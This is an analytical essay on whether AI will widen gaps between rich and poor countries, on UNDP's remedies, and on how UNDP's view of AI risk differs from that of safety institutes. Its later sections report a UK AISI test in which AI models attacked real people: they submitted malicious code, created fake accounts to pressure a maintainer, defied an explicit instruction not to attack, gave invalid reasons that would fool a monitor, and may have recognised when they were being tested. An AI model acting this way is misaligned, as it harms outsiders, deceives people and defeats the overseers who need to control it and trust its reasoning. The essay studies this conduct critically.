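The measurements are estimates, since nobody can count AI users exactly. The fall in young people's employment appears to come from American data, so it is weak evidence about jobs in Dhaka or Manila. UNDP's web page also gives conflicting figures for the share of surveyed firms that expect job losses, 75% in one place and one in four in the description of a graphic, so the 75% figure is best ignored until UNDP clarifies it.

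The first two rows are consistent because developing countries include China and India and hold most of the world's people, so they can supply most of the users even though the poorest countries have very few. According to more recent UNDP figures, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, and the gap is widening. This is a warning sign, but a modest one, because a gap in percentage points usually widens early in the spread of a technology, as it did with mobile phones, even if poorer countries catch up later.

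The projections in the table are estimates of what AI might add or damage, not forecasts of inequality between countries. The divergence is an inference from unequal starting points. Schellekens acknowledges the uncertainty, opening the presentation with a "humility check" that recalls Thomas Edison's prediction that films would replace books, and noting that estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary hugely.

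### Could cheap AI help poorer countries catch up?

UNDP accepts that AI may narrow the gaps between countries, but expects it to widen them overall. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful, calling AI a rare path to prosperity for developing economies. It argues that they can benefit without building enormous models, provided they adapt imported tools to their own languages and institutions. UNDP's 2025 report also supports this view, finding that AI helps the least skilled and experienced workers most. If the same holds across countries, those with few experts have the most to gain.

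Forecasts for Africa leave it unclear whether AI will make regions diverge. The IMF estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. The African Development Bank projects up to $1 trillion for the whole continent by 2035, roughly a third of its current output. If the IMF is right about Africa and UNDP is right about Asia-Pacific, AI would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in Sub-Saharan Africa and 2 in Asia-Pacific, and the two would diverge. But the estimates come from different institutions with different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

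Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that what is holding a country back may matter more. Cheap AI could help a great deal where clinics lack a doctor's expertise, but it will help much less where they lack medicines or power. According to VoxDev, a site where economists discuss development research, countries tend to underinvest in the surrounding skills and institutions because building them is slower and less visible than building a data centre.

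VoxDev also reports that AI threatens countries' hopes of growing through service exports, and cheap AI would make this threat worse. India grew partly by exporting software and back-office services, and other countries hoped to follow. AI can now do much of the simple online work that beginners sell abroad, such as copyediting and logo design. Equal access to AI would not prevent this kind of divergence between countries, because a client in London with the same AI tools as a freelancer in Nairobi may no longer need the freelancer.

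On balance, UNDP's forecast is plausible for the poorest countries and for those that were counting on exporting services. It is much less plausible for developing countries in general, since many of them are adopting AI quickly.

### Africa's shortage of compute

The shortage of compute is easiest to see in Africa. UNDP reports that only 5% of the continent's AI talent has the computing power it needs. The figure draws on Zindi, an online platform for data scientists, so it may not represent everyone in Africa who works on AI. According to UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, a start-up in a G7 country can try a new version of its model every 30 minutes during training, while an African one may wait up to six days, nearly 300 times as long. UNDP puts the investment gap at $30 billion. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre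 capacity, according to eTrade for all.

It is less clear how much of this Africa should build for itself. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) argues that without its own infrastructure, the continent will keep paying to use other people's, and even suggests assembling GPU systems locally. It also notes that half of Africa's people lack reliable electricity. UNDP responds that data centres attract investment in power and roads. However, they can also compete with households for scarce power. Small facilities make more sense for most countries than a national rival to Amazon's cloud business. UNDP is setting up such facilities, called "compute nodes", for start-ups and universities. They will run on renewable energy where possible, and UNDP expects them to cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year.

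### What the remedies have delivered

UNDP shares compute mainly through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which it runs with Italy's industry ministry. The hub opened in Rome in June 2025, has the G7's endorsement and works with 18 partner countries. In February 2026 it announced 1.5 million hours of GPU time for 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). An equal split would give each about 11,500 hours, enough to run 16 chips non-stop for a month. That is useful for adapting an existing model but too little to train a frontier one. Crane AI Labs, which the hub supports, has run a model in Luganda, a Ugandan language, on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* also reports seven partnerships with European companies, though signing a partnership is an early step.

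The hub has provided real help, but the machines are in Italy, and the package included credits from Amazon and Microsoft. Grigera warns that hopeful talk of choice could steer development money towards the companies that limit everyone else's options. The credits are free, but a start-up that builds its product on Microsoft's cloud is likely to become a paying customer when they run out.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative, with the African Development Bank, is larger and has delivered less. At its launch in February 2026, the partners hoped to raise up to $10 billion and generate up to 45 million jobs by 2035. By October, UNDP (2026) was describing $1 billion a year for a decade that "can contribute to" 25 million jobs. UNDP did not explain the lower number. Even the new target is only $400 per job, so nearly all of the jobs would have to come from other investment or AI-driven growth. The partners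 plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In October they were still moving "from launch to delivery" and reported no financed projects or new jobs.

The third remedy addresses dependence directly. In August 2026 UNDP and the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation that develops decentralised cloud technology, announced pilots to help governments run AI applications without relying solely on American cloud companies. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, reported that UNDP had not yet chosen the five pilot countries but expected to within about a month. One possible project would analyse medical scans from some 200,000 patients while keeping the data under the government's control. DFINITY was already working with Pakistan, which has several live applications that use DFINITY's tools.

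Storing the scans in their own country would reduce dependence on foreign governments and cloud companies, which would find it harder to read them or cut off access. But every pilot will use DFINITY's technology. If a health ministry's application runs only on that technology, the ministry has mostly exchanged one supplier for another, and a small foundation may be a riskier supplier than Amazon if it runs short of money or loses interest. DFINITY's founder, who has a product to sell, warns that a foreign "kill switch" could bring a country to a halt.

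UNDP plans to judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. None of these measures dependence on DFINITY. A better test would be to ask each ministry to move its application and data to another supplier without DFINITY's help, and record how long the move takes and what it costs. UNDP could add this test to the pilots now at little expense.

### A say in the rules

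Developing countries also want more influence over the rules. At a UN Security Council session on AI in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere. She argued that they should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, said 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended and urged governments to cooperate.

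The 128 delegations show how much attention AI now gets, but not how much influence they have. The countries that host the chips and models can ignore a UN text they dislike, and President Trump was dismissing concerns about AI risk as a "hoax" at the time. Developing countries may have more leverage as customers. UNDP proposes that neighbouring countries share compute, data and models, for example through a South-East Asian cloud for AI research, partly to strengthen their bargaining power. A dozen governments buying together could insist on audits and the right to take their data elsewhere, terms that a single small ministry would struggle to get.

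## How does UNDP's view of AI risk differ from that of the AI safety institutes?

Few governments have the skills to audit a frontier model, so ministries that win the right to an audit may have nobody to carry it out. Governments set up AI safety institutes to build those skills. UNDP means something different by AI safety. Its trust and safety programme looks for safeguards against local harms such as fraud, while the institutes mainly look for severe harm from the most capable models.

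### What the institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's science ministry. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's role as finding out what frontier models can do and exposing risks before they reach the public. Its researchers give a model a hard task and see how far it gets. In cybersecurity, the task may be to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The researchers often switch off the developer's safety filters to measure what the model can do without them.

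Some tests check whether a model could help a person do harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and others check whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. UK AISI treats the second problem as one of alignment, which its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case.

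UK AISI has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI affects productivity at work, and how to tackle AI-generated images of child abuse. It relies on developers' goodwill for some of its access, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Institutes in several countries compare methods through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI also coordinated the early work on the International AI Safety Report, which brings together scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025, after an interim one, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a page from Britain's science ministry (DSIT). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the interim report, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

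### The two views side by side

UNDP learns about AI mostly by using it. For *The choice of sustainable development in the age of AI* (2025), UNDP staff examined over 50 applications that UNDP teams had developed or supported. One helps coffee growers in Ecuador, Colombia and Costa Rica show where their beans come from, so that they can keep selling to the European Union under its deforestation rules. UNDP admits that this isn't the most advanced technology. The lessons UNDP draws are about who is on the team, whether the government owns the project and how the project is governed.

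| | UNDP | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Mainly vulnerable and excluded people, whom UNDP singles out in its principles | Potentially anyone, such as the software maintainer whom a model targeted in UK AISI's July 2026 test |
| How does harm arise? | People build existing injustices into AI, as UNDP's head warned in 2025 | People misuse a model, or it exceeds its instructions, the problem UK AISI investigated |
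| When? | Now: UNDP calls AI a "present-day tool" | Increasingly as models improve, which is why UK AISI tests before release |
| What counts as evidence? | Experience in the field, such as UNDP's review of its applications | Repeated tests, such as the 122 runs in UK AISI's July exercise |
| Which tools? | National assessments, training and advice, which UNDP provides | Tests of models and their safeguards, which UK AISI publishes |
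| Who must act? | Governments and local institutions, whose ownership UNDP considers essential | Developers and evaluators, with whom UK AISI is working on best practice |

These are differences of emphasis. UNDP also helps countries with cybersecurity, and its eMonitor+ tool, used in more than 25 countries, analyses disinformation and hate speech.

### Does AI act independently of us?

In his foreword to UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, Achim Steiner, then UNDP's Administrator, complained that public debate too often focuses on what AI might do in a distant future, whether utopian or dystopian. He called such deterministic views "profoundly misleading" because people are shaping the future through their choices now. The foreword isn't policy, but it shows how UNDP's head thought about AI risk.

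This is a fair criticism of prophecy, but safety institutes can warn of risks without prophesying. UK AISI wrote after its July incident that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was outside testing. A warning that something may happen unless people act still leaves them a choice. A town that knows the estimated chance of a flood can still decide to build a wall, and can use the estimate to decide how high to build it.

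Steiner also wrote that AI "does not act independently of us" but evolves through people's decisions and priorities. The UK AISI incident is a good test of that statement. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its own model, Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

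In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it, though nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

To find out why this happened, UK AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

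The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in at most 8%. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never did it, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests.

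Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' activity. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, all during cybersecurity tests, but did not cover the UK incident. UK AISI's test was also unusual because the institute had removed the filters and had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared unsolvable within the rules. But the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

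### Responsibility and intention

Steiner's statement could mean that people are responsible for AI, or that AI does only what people intend. The incident supports the first claim. The institute's staff chose to allow internet access and ran the exercise without live monitoring designed for it, and Anthropic trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though their evidence is indirect. If they are right, people's decisions shaped the model's behaviour in a way nobody wanted.

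The incident contradicts the second claim, because neither the institute nor Anthropic intended an attack on a stranger's software. People can be responsible for what an AI system does without having intended it, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. Steiner's point about decisions and priorities fits the claim about responsibility better, and it is sound when read that way. But the phrase "does not act independently of us" could still mislead a minister who is buying an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own.

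Suppose a health ministry tells an agent to obtain three quotations for a medicine by Friday. Two suppliers reply, and the agent forges the third quotation. The ministry's aim is legitimate and its staff are honest, so checking the project against UNDP's principle about purpose would not catch the forgery. The ministry would need to limit what the agent can do and monitor it while it works. UK AISI similarly concluded that, in its own tests, it should control internet access more tightly, monitor runs as they happen and assume that a capable model may exceed its remit.

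An explanation from the agent may not help much either. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, though many human programmers use them. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and therefore acceptable to target. An official reading such an explanation could easily approve the action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. UNDP's transparency principle will therefore work better if agencies keep a separate record of what an agent did.

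### Where the views meet

UNDP's safety principle calls for systems that are secure and resilient to "misuse or failure". This covers both of the institutes' main concerns if "failure" includes a model pursuing its task by forbidden means. UNDP does not specify in the published principle how to test for such behaviour, but the institutes have methods it could use.

Institutes could also learn from UNDP where to test. Protections can be weaker in some low-resource languages, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa. The essay by UNDP staff and colleagues from South Korea's AI Safety Institute begins to combine the two kinds of expertise. In its 2025 report, UNDP also thanks a contributor affiliated with the UK institute.

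The fullest attempt to treat both sets of risks together is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and their report does not represent the UN's official views. They write that AI's benefits and harms are unevenly distributed, and warn that concentration in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture. They also write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is growing evidence of agents violating instructions.

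The panel also connects these problems by finding that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and so depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. A government in that position cannot easily tell whether a model discriminates against its citizens or will follow its operators' instructions.

The United Nations (2026) included both concerns when it announced the report. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned that AI could widen inequality where institutions, skills and data were missing. The panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, so it leaves governments to decide how to divide a limited budget between the two concerns.

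### Open models and limits on misuse

The two views conflict most clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UNDP wants to improve access to open-source tools for countries that cannot afford proprietary models. A ministry that runs its own copy can adapt it and depends less on the supplier. But criminals can also adapt their copies, including by removing safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them.

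UK AISI has measured how quickly dangerous skills become available through open models. In 2026 it found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute also tested removing hazardous material from the training data of open models that work with proteins. This safeguard was effective, but it might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with a copy of the model can do.

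One alternative is managed access, in which a developer or government vets people before they can use a powerful tool. That could keep some attackers out, but it could also exclude a university in Accra with no contacts at an American lab. It would give the firms and countries that already dominate AI another way to decide who benefits.

Much of what UNDP promotes doesn't raise this dilemma. A crop-disease detector or a tool for scanning Serbian newspapers gives an attacker little help, so there is no good reason to restrict it. The dilemma arises with general models near the frontier, where a short delay before open release may be worthwhile. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, deliberately keeping that gap to allow time for testing and repairing vulnerable software would do little harm to most development projects. A permanent ban on open release would harm them more,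 because they would remain dependent on a few suppliers.

UNDP appears to have taken no public position on whether developers or governments should restrict powerful open models. It supports open tools and safe systems in general terms, but this doesn't resolve what to do about a model that is both useful to a clinic and dangerous if misused.

### Fast adoption and slower development

UNDP wants countries to adopt AI soon. It calls its main initiative the AI Sprint, and it ended its September 2025 essay by saying that the time to "engage, collaborate and act is now". Some people worried about frontier AI want companies to slow down until safety research catches up. In its account of the July incident, UK AISI writes that safety work must keep pace with capabilities, but it does not call for a slowdown. If safety work falls behind, slowing development is one of the few ways to let it catch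 up.

AI adoption and AI development can move at different speeds. Clinics that already use AI tools to screen for tuberculosis could keep using them during a pause in training larger models. Governments could also train nurses, digitise records and improve power supplies during the pause, which would make existing AI more useful.

A slowdown would still have downsides for poor countries. With GPT-4, performance improved far more in Hausa than in French, so speakers of languages like Hausa could lose the most from a slowdown. Its advocates should weigh this loss, even if they conclude that avoiding a catastrophe justifies it.

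UNDP doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it favours slowing frontier AI development. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has urged governments to act quickly on AI governance, which is compatible with either faster or slower development. When he launched the panel's report, he told governments "Do not wait" and promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with the technology (United Nations, 2026).

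### Which risks should a poor country put first?

The strongest argument for UNDP's emphasis is that the harms it focuses on are already happening and governments can act on them. An official can find wrongful benefit refusals, correct them and change the system, whereas a small ministry has much less influence over how a Californian company trains its next model. If the ministry's only AI specialist spends the year studying loss of control, nobody may check the welfare software it bought last month. The institutes' evidence also comes from unusual conditions, and their own researchers cannot say how often the same behaviour would occur elsewhere.

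The case for the institutes' emphasis is that some harms may be too severe to learn from afterwards. Unlike a wrongly refused benefit, which can be repaid with an apology, a biological attack cannot be undone. Testing can also reveal dangers that field experience would reveal too late. Before July 2026, UK AISI had not anticipated the extent to which a model would deceive real people, and in several cases only alert humans prevented worse results. The UN panel calls the wider problem an evidence dilemma, because by the time governments have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

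Frontier risks also concern countries that do not build frontier models. A hospital in Lusaka may run the same open-source software as one in London, so malicious code in that software could reach both. The Lusaka hospital may have fewer people to detect the attack and less money to recover from it. Countries without testing capacity would bear these risks but have little influence over the companies that create them.

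Not every poor country needs its own institute, since testing the same general model in 100 capitals would waste scarce expertise. Established institutes could share their results, and regional groups could test what those results leave out, such as local languages and the systems their governments use. UNDP is well placed to help because it could add a few questions about severe risks to its national AI Landscape Assessments: who receives warnings about a dangerous model, who can disconnect an agent from public systems, and which foreign institute the government would call for help.
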